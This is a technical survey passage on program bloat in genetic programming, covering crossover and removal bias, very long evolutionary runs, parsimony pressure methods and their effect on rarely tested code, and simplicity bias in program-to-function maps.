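### The tiny programs that crossover keeps making

Crossover leaves the average size of programs unchanged but alters the spread of sizes around it. In a population of full binary trees with 15 nodes each, a child is a single node if the first cut falls on the root and the second on a leaf. If cut points are chosen uniformly, this happens in 1/15 × 8/15, or about 3.6 per cent, of crossovers. Other children must be larger than their parents to keep the average at 15 nodes.

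Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out where this leads when selection plays no part. For binary trees, the proportion of programs with n functions approaches:

Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n+1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ

C(2n+1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and the average program size determines p. They could not prove the formula, but it closely matched numerical checks and simulations with populations of 100,000.

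For an average size of 15 nodes, p is about 0.358, and the formula gives:

| Nodes | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 7 | 7.7% |
| 9 or more | 52.0% |

Almost half the programs have seven nodes or fewer, and programs that small are useless on most practical problems. If selection rejected all of them and treated the rest equally, the parents would average about 26 nodes. Crossover among those parents would then produce more tiny programs, which selection would also discard. The theory of crossover bias holds that this cycle causes bloat. Unlike removal bias, this explanation doesn't require inactive code or a difference in harm between large and small cuts.

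The formula also shows that crossover samples programs very unevenly. When programs average about 27 nodes, it recreates any particular one-node program about once in 16 crossovers, any particular five-node program about once in 448, and any particular 21-node program less than once in 77 million.

Dignum and Poli, in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, used this repetition to test the theory. They gave every program the same fitness, but barred any program that had already appeared more than a set number of times from becoming a parent. The rule did not depend on length, but it tended to exclude short programs because those were the ones that kept reappearing. Average program size rose, and it rose faster when the limit was lower. Even with a limit of 200, programs grew substantially. When they added the rule to ordinary selection on a second problem, in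 which programs steer a simulated ant towards food, programs grew faster than usual unless the limit was high.

The experiment shows that discarding short programs is enough to cause growth. It does not show how much this contributes to growth in an ordinary run, because the rule discarded programs that selection might have kept.

Dignum and Poli also used the theory to predict that size limits, which GP users impose to stop bloat, would speed up growth at first. They had found that a length limit makes crossover produce even more of the shortest programs, so selection would have more of them to reject. The prediction held on the problem of determining whether the number of 1s among four inputs is even. For the first 10 to 15 generations, the most common program length was higher under tighter limits. Dignum and Poli advised applying a limit only after programs have grown past some threshold.

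Crossover bias could also explain why some populations never bloat. In Langdon's trapped curve-fitting run, a three-node program was the best available, so selection did not work against small programs. But the protective hypothesis can explain that run too, because crossover easily reproduces a tiny program when the population is full of copies of it.

### Measuring damage by branch size

Soule and Heckendorn, whose mutation experiment supported protection, also measured how the harm from crossover depends on the sizes of the branches removed and added. In each generation they sampled, they carried out 250,000 extra crossovers and measured the change in fitness. Harm rose with the size of the removed branch but hardly depended on the size of the added one.

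Removal bias requires this asymmetry, and Soule and Heckendorn also took it as evidence against drift. If longer programs kept their fitness more often only because there are more of them, a child's length should matter, however it reached that length. Adding ten more nodes and removing ten fewer produce children of the same length, so both should improve the odds of keeping fitness by a similar amount. In the experiment, only removing fewer nodes made much difference.

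The result is a serious problem for drift as an account of what happens in a single crossover, but a smaller one for the broader claim that the population moves towards longer programs because more of them have the same fitness. Langdon and his co-authors trace particular mechanisms of growth back to the shape of the space of programs, and removal bias could be one way crossover reaches the longer programs. But this defence makes the drift hypothesis harder to test, because it doesn't predict much about which crossovers should succeed.

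The measurements cannot distinguish removal bias from Luke's theory that the depth of the cut is what matters. Cuts that remove large branches are usually close to the root, so both explanations predict the same pattern. An experiment to tell them apart would have to compare branches of different sizes removed at the same depth.

Size-fair crossover reduces growth, but removal bias and drift explain this equally well, so the result does not favour either theory. As Poli and colleagues describe the method, the system chooses the first cut at random, measures the branch it will remove, and then restricts the second cut so that the inserted branch is not much larger. Under removal bias, growth slows because a small safe cut can no longer be followed by a large insertion. Under drift, it slows because each child is close to its parent in length, so the population spreads more slowly into the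 region where most programs lie.

Cases where programs grow without unequal exchanges are more informative. Brameier's programs grew although each mutation inserted or deleted at most one instruction, so removal bias in its original form was not responsible. Poli and colleagues also describe a simulation by Banzhaf and Langdon that represented each program only by its fitness and the lengths of its active and inactive code. Mutation in this model was not biased toward longer or shorter programs. The simulated populations still behaved much like real ones in several respects, although their programs had no branches or depth. Removal bias and modification depth may be important in tree-based GP, but neither is necessary for growth in general.

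### Why the top of a tree stops changing

Soule and Heckendorn also concluded from their measurements that evolution effectively fixes the nodes near the root from the first random population onwards. The top three levels of a binary tree contain at most seven nodes, so in a tree of 1,000 nodes, a uniformly placed cut falls there at most 0.7 per cent of the time. A cut there usually replaces a large part of the program and is nearly always fatal.

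A child also takes its root from its first parent unless the cut falls on the root. As a few families of programs take over the population, their roots spread with them. Selection therefore settles the top-level structure of later programs while all the candidates are random and most perform badly. Soule and Heckendorn considered this a serious disadvantage of tree-shaped programs.

Langdon's multiplexer runs show how stable the working code near the root can become. One program from generation 400 had 111 effective nodes out of 15,495, one from generation 500 had 141 out of 16,831, and their effective parts looked much alike. By generation 4,000, trees in the population ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet almost all of them shared the same 82 effective nodes. These observations begin hundreds of generations into the run, so they don't show that the core dates back to the first population.

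Crossovers near the core were also far more likely to reduce fitness. During the 500 generations after the population first converged, 99.6 per cent of crossovers changed only code beneath a constant, and fewer than one in 250 of the resulting children lost fitness. The remaining crossovers produced about two children per generation, about 40 per cent of which lost fitness.

In an intricate structure, a part's position therefore matters as well as its usefulness, and the first useful rule to reach the root constrains how evolution can add others. An evolved program for the hospital's drug supply might check stock levels at the root and handle recalls deep in one branch. Crossover could rewrite the recall branch many times with little effect on the score, while the stock check stayed the same. Evolution would also have difficulty moving the recall check to the root later, even if checking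 for recalls first would work better.

### Runs of up to a million generations

If longer programs always had an advantage, growth would never stop. Langdon and Banzhaf looked for a limit by evolving programs to match the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. They used populations of 4,000, 500 and 48 programs, because smaller populations left more memory for each program.

All ten populations of 4,000 reached the limit of 15 million nodes within 12,000 generations. Between generations 10 and 1,000, average tree size grew in proportion to the number of generations raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9. For populations of 500, the power was between 1.4 and 2.2. Most runs therefore grew more slowly than the quadratic rate Langdon had forecast. The trees were roughly as deep as random trees of their size are expected to be.

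Programs also kept improving, although bloat slowed the search. In the larger populations, hundreds or even thousands of generations each produced a better program, though the later gains were tiny. One run with a population of 48 found its last improvement in generation 752,071, in a tree of 13 million nodes.

Most of the growth in these runs took place in populations whose members nearly all had the same fitness. In one run with 500 programs, all had the same fitness in 30 per cent of generations. After the final improvement, crossover produced an average of only 0.38 children of lower fitness per generation. Rejecting them was enough to double the average size of the trees over the remaining 2,819 generations.

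Even a few failures can matter because each one affects several tournaments. With tournaments of seven and two parents per child, a population of 500 holds 1,000 tournaments per generation. Langdon calculated that a single unfit program takes part in about 14 of them. Those 14 slightly favour larger programs, while the rest select at random.

He also estimated the size at which this pressure should fade. If the working core has K nodes and a tree has S, a random cut hits the core with probability K/S. A population of M programs will then suffer about M × K/S such hits per generation. This falls to one when:

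S ≈ M × K

Beyond that size, whole generations pass without crossover damaging any program, so selection has no damaged programs to remove and average size drifts up or down at random. If the trees shrink enough, crossover hits the core more often and growth resumes. For a population of 500 and a core of 497 nodes, the balance point is about 250,000 nodes.

Langdon tested the estimate in ten multiplexer runs of 100,000 generations with populations of 50, for which he expected a balance point near 25,000 nodes. The median of the average tree size was 42,507, less than twice the estimate. But the largest trees in each run reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes before sizes fell again, so the formula roughly predicts typical tree size but not the maximum. Most of these small populations also failed to solve the problem, so Langdon had to guess the size of the core from larger populations.

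The curve-fitting problem has no such clear balance point. A multiplexer program can have only 65 different scores, but the error against a curve can change by tiny amounts, so even a slight disturbance to a huge tree can make it measurably worse. Langdon and Banzhaf saw program size stop trending upward only in a few unsuccessful runs with populations of 48 programs. Of the 11 runs at that size, four reached a million generations and seven ran out of memory. One of the four did not bloat, because the population settled on a small tree that crossover could copy reliably. Two others found similar small trees but bloated after thousands of generations, when crossover produced larger versions. Langdon and Banzhaf left open whether bloat on continuous problems would eventually stop if memory were unlimited.

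One run of a million generations is especially relevant to intricate goals. From generation 19 onwards, its best programs returned about 0.077 whatever the input. Earlier programs had matched the curve closely at more points, but selection eliminated them because their average error was higher. Even so, trees in this run grew to more than 60 million nodes.

### When a language model writes the edits

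Removal bias, modification depth and crossover bias all depend on crossover cutting programs at random points, so they should matter much less when a language model proposes the edits. The model can read a program before changing it, rewrite the top without destroying the rest, and remove a large block because it is redundant. It also has no obvious tendency to produce one-node programs.

Code can still grow. Van Stein and Kotthoff saw complexity rise under repeated prompting, which suggests a bias in the edits themselves, and the surplus code that Zhang and colleagues removed with length controls could have the same source. Neither result shows how much selection contributed. Researchers could find out by giving the model the same prompts but choosing the parents at random. If the code still grew, the model's edits would be the cause.

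Drift could also lengthen programs, because any programming language has more long programs than short ones that do the same job. But it would need time and many neutral changes. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, the best program was typically only a few edits away from the starting one, so the modest growth in those runs is little evidence about what hundreds or thousands of successive edits by a language model would do.

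## Parsimony pressure and what it deletes

Bloat in ordinary GP depends on selection favouring longer programs, so users can counter it by making selection favour shorter ones. GP researchers use the term "parsimony pressure" for any selection against size. This pressure can stop programs from growing, but it also deletes working code that adds too little to the score.

### A price for every node

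The simplest form subtracts a fixed amount of fitness for each node:

adjusted fitness = f(x) − c × size(x)

Here f(x) is the original fitness of program x, and the parsimony coefficient c is the penalty per node. Selection uses the adjusted fitness, but the system still needs the original fitness to detect a solution and stop the run, as Poli and colleagues note.

The value of c can determine which program has the best score. The four programs from the size evolution example have these adjusted scores at three different prices:

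| Size | Fitness | c = 0.01 | c = 0.06 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −2 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | −4 |
| 40 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | −5 |

At a penalty of 0.01, the longest program still has the best score, and fitness-proportional selection gives an expected mean size of 28.6, barely less than the 28.75 without a penalty. At 0.06, the 20-node program has the best score. At 0.2, the scores rank the programs from shortest to longest, so the least fit program has the best score.

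In real runs too, according to Poli and colleagues, programs still bloat when c is too small. When c is too large, fitness has almost no effect on selection, and the population converges on tiny, useless programs. Good values of c depend on the problem, the building blocks and the settings of the run, so a coefficient that works on one problem may fail on another.

Ratle and Sebag add that the best value may differ between the beginning and the end of a run. One likely reason is that late improvements tend to be small. With a penalty of 0.06 per node, a refinement that adds 0.05 to fitness lowers the overall score even if it needs only one extra node.

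### When a block of code pays for itself

Suppose a program has size s and fitness f, and adding a block of d nodes would raise its fitness by g. The adjusted fitness is f − c × s without the block and f + g − c × (s + d) with it. The second is higher only if:

g > c × d

The program's size cancels out, so the block faces the same test in a short program as in a long one.

If fitness is an average over test cases, a clause that matters in few cases has a low g. At c = 0.06, a 10-node clause must add at least 0.6 to average fitness. A clause that adds 4 points in 5 per cent of cases raises the average by only 0.2, so selection works against it, even if it is always correct when it applies. To survive, it would have to add more than 12 points each time, apply in more than 15 per cent of cases, or have no more than three nodes.

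The rules for the hospital's drug supply show the order in which a rising price would delete clauses. Suppose each clause takes 10 nodes and is worth 4 points whenever it applies:

| Clause | Share of test cases | Fitness earned (g) | Favoured only if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder low stock | 90% | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Quarantine recalled stock | 5% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Release recalled stock if a doctor signs | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
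| Any clause that the tests never trigger | 0% | 0 | No positive price |

Parsimony pressure tends to delete an exception to an exception before the exception itself, because the nested one applies less often. A clause that the tests never trigger would otherwise have no effect on fitness, but any penalty on size lowers the fitness of a program that contains it.

Users can protect the recall clause by awarding more points for handling a recall or by including more recalls in the tests. The clause can also survive by sharing code, because only the nodes it adds count against it. If it reused a stock check from elsewhere in the program and needed only three nodes of its own, its size penalty would be 0.18, less than the 0.2 points it gains. Parsimony pressure therefore favors compact ways of writing a rule as well as leaving rules out.

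Padding has a g of zero, so it fails the test at any price. Yet bloat continues when c is small, and the protective hypothesis offers one explanation. The test compares programs before crossover, while padding helps afterwards by making damage to their children less likely. Take the earlier program with fitness 10 and 20 active nodes. If it has S nodes in total, subtracting the penalty before applying Nordin and Banzhaf's formula gives an effective fitness of:

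(10 − c × S) × (1 − 14.4 / S)

This is highest when S = 12/√c. With a penalty of 0.0001 per node, the best size is 1,200 nodes, of which 1,180 do nothing. At 0.06, the best size is about 49, so 29 inactive nodes still help. Yet the same penalty deletes a working 10-node clause that contributes 0.2. Padding becomes a pure loss only above 0.36, where the penalty on the active code alone takes more than 7 of the program's 10 points.

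### Setting the price from the population

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived a way to calculate c instead of guessing it. Under fitness-proportional selection, the expected change in mean size equals the covariance of size and fitness divided by mean fitness. The covariance is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter. Subtracting c × size from every program's fitness changes the covariance to:

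Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size)

Var(size) is the variance of program sizes. The expected change in mean size is zero when this expression is zero, which gives:

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

For the four programs, the covariance is 7.5 and the variance is 125, so c is 0.06. The adjusted scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 add up to 2, so selection picks the programs with probabilities of 20, 40, 10 and 30 per cent. The expected mean size is 2 + 8 + 3 + 12 = 25, the same as before. This result depends on fitness-proportional selection. With tournaments of seven, the same adjusted scores give an expected mean of about 22.4, because tournaments use only the ranking of the scores.

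The ratio of covariance to variance, c, is the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against size, or the average gain in fitness per extra node in the current population. A block therefore improves a program's penalized score only if it adds more fitness per node than c. The same block could survive in a population where extra code brings little benefit and disappear from one where extra code brings a lot. If shorter programs tend to be fitter, c is negative and the method rewards length.

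The system recalculates c every generation. In Poli and colleagues' 500-generation runs on the six-input multiplexer, mean program size drifted only slightly from its starting value. A variant lets the user choose a target size for each generation. In different runs, mean size stayed at 150 nodes, rose by one node per generation, or oscillated between 100 and 200 nodes. In another set of runs, programs grew freely until they averaged 250 nodes and then stayed at that size. The method tightly controls average program size, but the score still determines which code the programs contain.

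### Limits, ties and trade-offs

In *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure*, Luke and Panait (2002) call a penalty parametric when a formula combines size and raw fitness into one score. Several other methods avoid such a formula and treat rarely used code differently.

The oldest way to control bloat is a hard limit on program size or depth. When a child exceeds the limit, many systems put a copy of its parent into the next generation instead. Programs near the limit are the most likely to produce oversized children, so the system copies them most often, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. The system can avoid this by giving the oversized child a fitness of zero or by repeating the crossover. Poli and colleagues report that depth limits produce bushy trees with most branches at full depth, while size limits produce long, stringy trees.

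As a rule of thumb, Poli and colleagues suggest setting the size limit 50 to 200 per cent above the estimated size of the smallest possible solution. Extra nodes aren't penalised below the limit, so a rare clause can survive if it fits. A depth limit restricts exceptions within exceptions more, because each level of nesting makes the tree deeper.

Some mutation operators shrink programs directly. Shrink mutation replaces a branch with a single leaf, and hoist mutation replaces it with one of its own sub-branches. Hoisting could turn "if the drug is recalled, quarantine it, otherwise reorder it" into "reorder it". If no test includes a recall, the shorter program scores just as well.

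In the Tarpeian method, the system randomly selects some of the programs that are longer than average and gives them a fitness of zero. These programs cannot become parents, and the system saves time by never running them. If it eliminates 20 per cent of above-average-length programs, a program above the average length needs 1.25 times the fitness of one below it to have the same expected number of children under fitness-proportional selection. The linear penalty grows with length, but under the Tarpeian method a program one node above the average is as likely to be eliminated as one a thousand nodes above it.

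Lexicographic parsimony pressure prefers the smaller of two programs only when their fitness is equal, so any gain in fitness outweighs any number of extra nodes. The recall clause would survive if it raised fitness by 0.2, or even 0.0002, but a program with a clause that never affects the score would lose to the same program without it.

Multi-objective selection treats high fitness and small size as separate aims. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Among the four example programs, only the 30-node program is dominated, because the 20-node program has the same fitness. The system can keep the other three, since each offers a different trade-off. A program with a rarely used clause could therefore survive alongside a shorter version without it. This does not protect an untested clause, because removing it gives a smaller program with the same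 fitness, which dominates the original.

Since the share of good programs levels off beyond a certain length, Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, argue that a search should ideally use programs just long enough to achieve the best fitness. Operator equalisation aims for this by accepting or rejecting children according to their length, so that the population follows a chosen distribution of sizes. Silva, in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, called it the most successful method of controlling bloat then available. She proposed that it succeeded because it breeds surplus children and adjusts size limits during the run, both of which were already features of older methods.

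### Deleting only the inactive code

*Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule, Foster and Dickinson, 1996) compared penalizing program length with removing just the code that does nothing. Only the penalty kept program size within bounds. Without either control, programs grew indefinitely whether or not growth improved them, and most of the added code was non-functional. Removing that code did not stop the growth, which then came mostly from functional code that never ran.

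Code that could work but never runs includes useless branches and clauses for events that did not occur in the tests. Removing provably inert code such as `0*X` leaves both in place, while a length penalty penalizes both. A method that limited program size by deleting all code that did not run would also delete the untested recall clause.

Removing inactive code can also make the search worse. Ratle and Sebag cite earlier observations that pruning it in every generation significantly reduces GP's performance, perhaps because it protects against crossover. Their own search has no crossover and did well without inactive code, so how much pruning hurts may depend on how much damage crossover does.

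### Proofs about searches with and without size control

Mathematicians have studied size control on artificial problems simple enough for exact proofs. In two such problems, ORDER and MAJORITY, a program is a binary tree whose inner nodes only join their branches. Each leaf contains a positive literal xᵢ or its negative x̄ᵢ, for one of n variables. In ORDER, a variable scores one point if its first positive leaf comes before any of its negative ones. In MAJORITY, it scores one point if it has at least one positive leaf and at least as many positive leaves as negative ones. Any number of different trees can therefore have the same score.

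Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, analysed a search that keeps a single program. At each step it makes one or a few random changes, each inserting, deleting or relabelling a leaf, and replaces the old program with the new one if its score is no lower. With size control, it also rejects a longer program with the same score.

The table gives the expected number of steps to reach a perfect score, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of leaves at the start and T_max is the largest size reached during the search.

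| Problem | With tie-breaking by size | Without size control |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | T + n log n | At most n × T_max |
| MAJORITY | T + n log n | At least T + n log n, at most T log T + n (log n)³ |

Without size control, the result for ORDER is incomplete because it depends on how large the program becomes. On MAJORITY, Doerr and colleagues proved that bloat can slow the search only by logarithmic factors. If the starting program is small, the largest possible slowdown is a factor of about (log n)², or roughly 48 for 1,000 variables. Breaking ties by size is safe on these problems because the search can reach a perfect score through single changes that each raise the score or shorten the program.

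*Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) changes MAJORITY so that this is no longer true. In its +c-MAJORITY problem, a variable scores only if its positive leaves outnumber its negative ones by at least c. Here c is a margin, not the parsimony coefficient.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the program has no leaf for x₁. Adding one positive leaf makes the program longer without changing the score, so tie-breaking rejects the change. The search therefore never adds the second leaf, which would earn the point. Relabelling an existing leaf avoids the extra length, but a program that starts with fewer than n leaves does not have enough leaves to spare. Kötzing and colleagues proved that, for any margin above 1, a search that starts this small and makes one change at a time will never reach a perfect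 score.

In experiments with a margin of 2 and larger starting programs of 10n leaves, the search with size control also failed every time. Without size control, it succeeded in a reasonable number of steps, because single leaves could accumulate until they formed a pair. Allowing several insertions at once helps little, because the chance of adding all the required leaves together falls as n⁻ᶜ.

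A clause with several parts could face the same obstacle. If the recall clause needs a test, a branch and an action, and none of them raises fitness until all are present, tie-breaking by size prevents the search from assembling them one at a time. Tie-breaking would not remove the complete clause as long as it raised fitness at all, so size control can stop a search from finding an intricate structure that it would have kept. The obstacle is insurmountable only for a search that keeps one program and always rejects longer ones of equal fitness. In a population, a longer program with no advantage can still win a tournament by luck.

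Kötzing and colleagues also constructed a problem on which search fails without size control. In 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY, a variable scores only if at least two-thirds of its leaves are positive, and larger majorities earn a bonus. One positive leaf alone scores 1.5, two score 1.75, and three score 1.875. Without size control, the program keeps growing as it gains these shrinking bonuses. Variables that have not yet scored accumulate positive and negative leaves at random, which makes a two-thirds majority increasingly unlikely, and some fixed fraction of the variables will almost certainly never score. With size control, the search removes unhelpful leaves while the program is still small, and almost certainly gets every variable to score.

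Without the bonus, both versions of the search succeeded in experiments, but the one with size control was faster, typically taking about 9n log n steps compared with about 32n log n for the other.

A simple form of crossover solved all three problems with size control on. It joins two whole programs under a new root, then runs the size-controlled search on the combined program. A random starting program scores on some of the variables, and a population of moderate size probably covers all of them. Joining programs transfers working groups of leaves intact, so the search no longer has to build each group from parts that score nothing alone. This crossover is much simpler than the kind GP users rely on, but its success suggests that size control does less harm when new code is added in complete, working pieces.

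### Size and performance on new data

Besides saving time and memory, parsimony pressure may make programs work better on data they were not selected on. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, derived a limit on how much worse a fitted formula can perform on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every formula f within given limits on size and depth satisfies:

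L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(log|T| / m) + C₃√(log(1/δ) / m)

L(f) is the expected error on new data and L̂(f) is the error on m training examples. The maximum number of nodes is s, and |T| is the number of tree structures that the limits allow. R limits the size of the adjustable constants, G measures how strongly predictions respond to them, and B is the largest value a prediction can take. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers.

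The term with RG reflects the risk of tuning constants to chance patterns in the data, and the term with log|T| reflects the risk of choosing a structure that fits by luck. Since log|T| grows roughly in proportion to s, quadrupling the size limit about doubles both terms. Quadrupling the amount of data halves them.

Nomura and colleagues interpret parsimony pressure as capacity control: it leaves the search fewer structures in which to find one that fits the training data by chance. Their theorem covers fixed limits on size, and a penalty is only a substitute for such a limit. They point out that the bound describes the worst case and may be far from the actual error. The bound does not show that the shorter of two programs with equal training error will do better on new data.

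The bound is a reason to distrust small exceptions, because a clause that improves only a few training cases may be fitting noise. But a genuine recall clause can raise the score by exactly as much as a spurious one, and a length penalty applies equally to both. The bound also concerns average error on cases drawn from the same source as the training data. Deleting a clause worth 4 points in 5 per cent of cases worsens that average by only 0.2, however serious the failures are for the patients affected.

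More data can help to separate the two kinds of clause if the size penalty is set appropriately. Poli and colleagues describe a version of parsimony pressure based on minimum description length, which adds the bits needed to write down the program to the bits needed to record its errors on all the test cases. Suppose the 10-node recall clause takes 40 bits and saves 5 bits each time it prevents an error. With 100 cases, of which five involve a recall, it saves 25 bits and is not worth keeping. With 1,000 cases it saves 250 bits and is worth keeping, while a clause that fits an accident in the first 100 cases would probably save little more than before. A fixed size penalty on average fitness does not become more lenient as cases are added, because recalls still make up 5 per cent of the cases and the penalty for the clause stays the same.

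## Why long programs often behave simply

A very long program can behave very simply, as in the run where Langdon and Banzhaf's trees kept growing although the best of them gave almost the same output for every input. The biological terms "genotype" and "phenotype" help describe such cases. The genotype is the structure that mutation and crossover change, which in tree-based GP is the whole tree. GP researchers use "phenotype" both for the part of the code that affects the output and for the function the program computes. Bloat is growth of the genotype, and the phenotype may grow much less.

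### The small program inside the large one

In *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*, Wolfgang Banzhaf and Illya Bakurov measured both as programs evolved. They used five real-world prediction problems, with 100 programs per population, 100 generations and no limit on depth.

To extract the phenotype, the algorithm records the output of every branch of a tree on every training example. Among branches with identical outputs, it replaces the largest with a copy of the smallest, and repeats this until no branch has a smaller equivalent. If a tree contains both `x+x+x` and `3*x`, the longer branch becomes a copy of the shorter one.

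The extracted programs were on average a third to half the size of the full trees, and they also grew during the runs, but much more slowly. Langdon's multiplexer trees contained a far larger share of inactive code, though his runs lasted thousands of generations.

Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried treating branches as equivalent when their outputs were close. This made the programs 10 to 20 times smaller, but it also removed useful code. With the roughest approximations, the best programs hardly improved during the run, and one shrank to a single node.

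Even the exact version preserves behaviour only on the training examples. If none of them included a recall, the extracted program would omit the hospital program's recall clause, even though that clause would affect the full program's behaviour as soon as a recall occurred.

### Most programs compute a few functions

Simple functions are also common among programs that nobody has selected. Poli and colleagues illustrate this with trees built from NAND gates, which return false only when both inputs are true. Three true-or-false inputs have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. The nine trees with one gate compute only six of them. Larger trees can compute more, but beyond a certain size, the share of trees that compute each function hardly changes.

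The functions' shares differ so much that Poli and colleagues plot them on a scale from one in ten million to one in ten. If the functions were equally common, each would have a share of about 0.4 per cent. The drift hypothesis relies on the same levelling off.

Researchers have proved that such limits exist for several kinds of program, including trees without side effects and machine code without loops. Programs with loops may never halt. In one simple machine language with loops, the chance that a random program of length L halts is proportional to 1/√L, so programs four times as long halt half as often.

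*Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) examines why the shares are so unequal. Its programs have six instructions, each of which applies AND, OR, NAND or NOR to two stored values and saves the result. There are 200 possible instructions, so there are 200⁶, or 64 trillion, possible programs. In a random sample of a billion, almost 109 million always returned false, and 17 of the 256 functions did not appear at all.

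The researchers measured a function's complexity by the fewest active instructions in any program they found for it. Calling the three inputs A, B and C, four of the functions compare as follows:

| Function | Fewest active instructions found | Programs per billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 47 million |
| A OR (B AND C) | 2 | 1.4 million |
| (A OR B) AND NOT (B AND C) | 3 | 46,000 |
| A, but reversed when B and C are both true | 4 | 772 |

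Long programs often behave simply because a simple function leaves most of the program free to vary. Any program that ends by saving A AND A as its output computes A, whatever the earlier instructions do. One program in 200 ends this way, whether it has six instructions or six thousand. Any particular sequence of four final instructions occurs in only one program in 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, so complex functions stay rare however long the programs are.

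Hu and colleagues make the same point by counting the unused instructions. If a function needs only two of the six instructions, the other four can vary in up to 1.6 billion ways, compared with at most 200 ways for the one left over when a function needs five. In *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions*, Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa (2024) conclude that the freedom to vary unused instructions explains why the number of programs for a function falls exponentially with its complexity.

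### An exception that the tests leave out

The last function in the table is a rule with an exception: return A, unless B and C are both true, in which case return the opposite. Suppose the tests never include a case in which B and C are both true. Six of the eight possible inputs remain, and four functions give the right answer on all of them:

| Function | Output when B and C are both true | Share of programs that pass the six tests |
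|---|---|---|
| A | Same as A | 94.6% |
| A OR (B AND C) | Always true | 2.8% |
| A AND NOT (B AND C) | Always false | 2.6% |
| A, but reversed when B and C are both true | Opposite of A | 0.0016% |

The shares come from the counts that Hu and colleagues report. Suppose a population starts with the full exception and mutates at random, and selection removes only programs that fail a test. If any passing program can eventually mutate into any other, and each change is as likely as its reverse, then in the long run the population will have the plain rule about 95 per cent of the time and the correct exception about one time in 64,000.

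All the programs have six instructions, so this process cannot favour short ones. The exception disappears because far more programs lack it than contain it. Letting the programs grow would not bring it back, because the shares of programs with and without it settle at unequal values. If each program receives a fixed number of mutations, more inactive code might slow the loss, but it would not make the exception likely to return.

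Once the tests include the two missing cases, only programs with the full exception earn a perfect score, so selection can preserve the exception even though it is rare. Random change pushes behaviour towards simplicity, but it cannot remove a detail if selection reliably rejects programs without it.

Finding the exception in the first place is still difficult. Hu and colleagues searched for this function with all eight cases counting towards the score. Each search tried 2,000 mutations and accepted any that did not lower the score. Many searches ended with one case wrong. The near misses that the searches visited most often were A OR (B AND C) and A AND NOT (B AND C), which are much simpler than the target and over a thousand times as common.

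### A limit on how common a complex output can be

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, found a similar pattern in systems as different as folding RNA and a model of financial trading. For many systems, the probability that a random input produces the output x is at most roughly:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a × K(x) − b)

K(x), the description length of x, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on x. If a is 1 and b is 0, an output with a description length of 10 bits can come from at most one input in 1,024. For an output with a description length of 20 bits, the maximum is about one in a million.

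The bound follows from the fact that common outputs have short descriptions. A program that contains the system's rules can run the system on every input, count how often each output occurs, and assign the shortest codes to the most common outputs. An output that comes from one input in 1,024 gets a code of about 11 bits. If the rules are also short, the rules and the code together give a short description of the output, so an output without a short description must be rare.

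The bound applies only to nonlinear systems with simple rules, many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. As an example of complex rules, Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit strings by a grid of random numbers and converted each result to 0 or 1. More than half the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The random grid determined which outputs were common.

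Even when the conditions hold, the bound does not guarantee that a system favours some outputs over others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that the theory predicts only what form a bias will take if there is one. The bound also does not imply that most outputs will be simple. Each 20-bit output may be a thousand times rarer than each 10-bit output, but there are about a thousand times as many of them.

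A simple output can also be rare, because the formula gives only an upper bound on its probability. Dingle and colleagues found many outputs far below the bound and could not fully explain them. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, a later paper, shows that such outputs come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, so even together these outputs must be rare. A random input usually produces an output whose probability is fairly close to the bound. But random variation may still fail to find a particular simple behaviour that designers want.

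### Evolution without a reward for simplicity

Many proteins join into symmetrical groups. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) proposes that symmetrical structures are common because they take less genetic information to build, so random mutations produce them more often. Another explanation is that symmetry is useful.

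In one simulation, genes specified square tiles that stick together. Fitness depended only on the number of tiles in the finished shape and was highest at 16. All 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit, but the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30 per cent of those that evolved. How often a shape evolved closely matched how often random genes produced it.

The simulation shows that a strong bias toward symmetry can arise without selection for it. Johnston and colleagues found a similar relationship between frequency and complexity in a database of 34,287 protein complexes. It is less certain that the same process explains the pattern in real proteins, because selection may also favour symmetry there.

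They also studied natural RNA molecules. Molecules of 30 units can fold into about three million structures, but only 17,603 appear in the database they used. Structures that were more common among random sequences also tended to be more common in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. For molecules of 100 units, which they grouped by overall shape, the correlation was 0.92.

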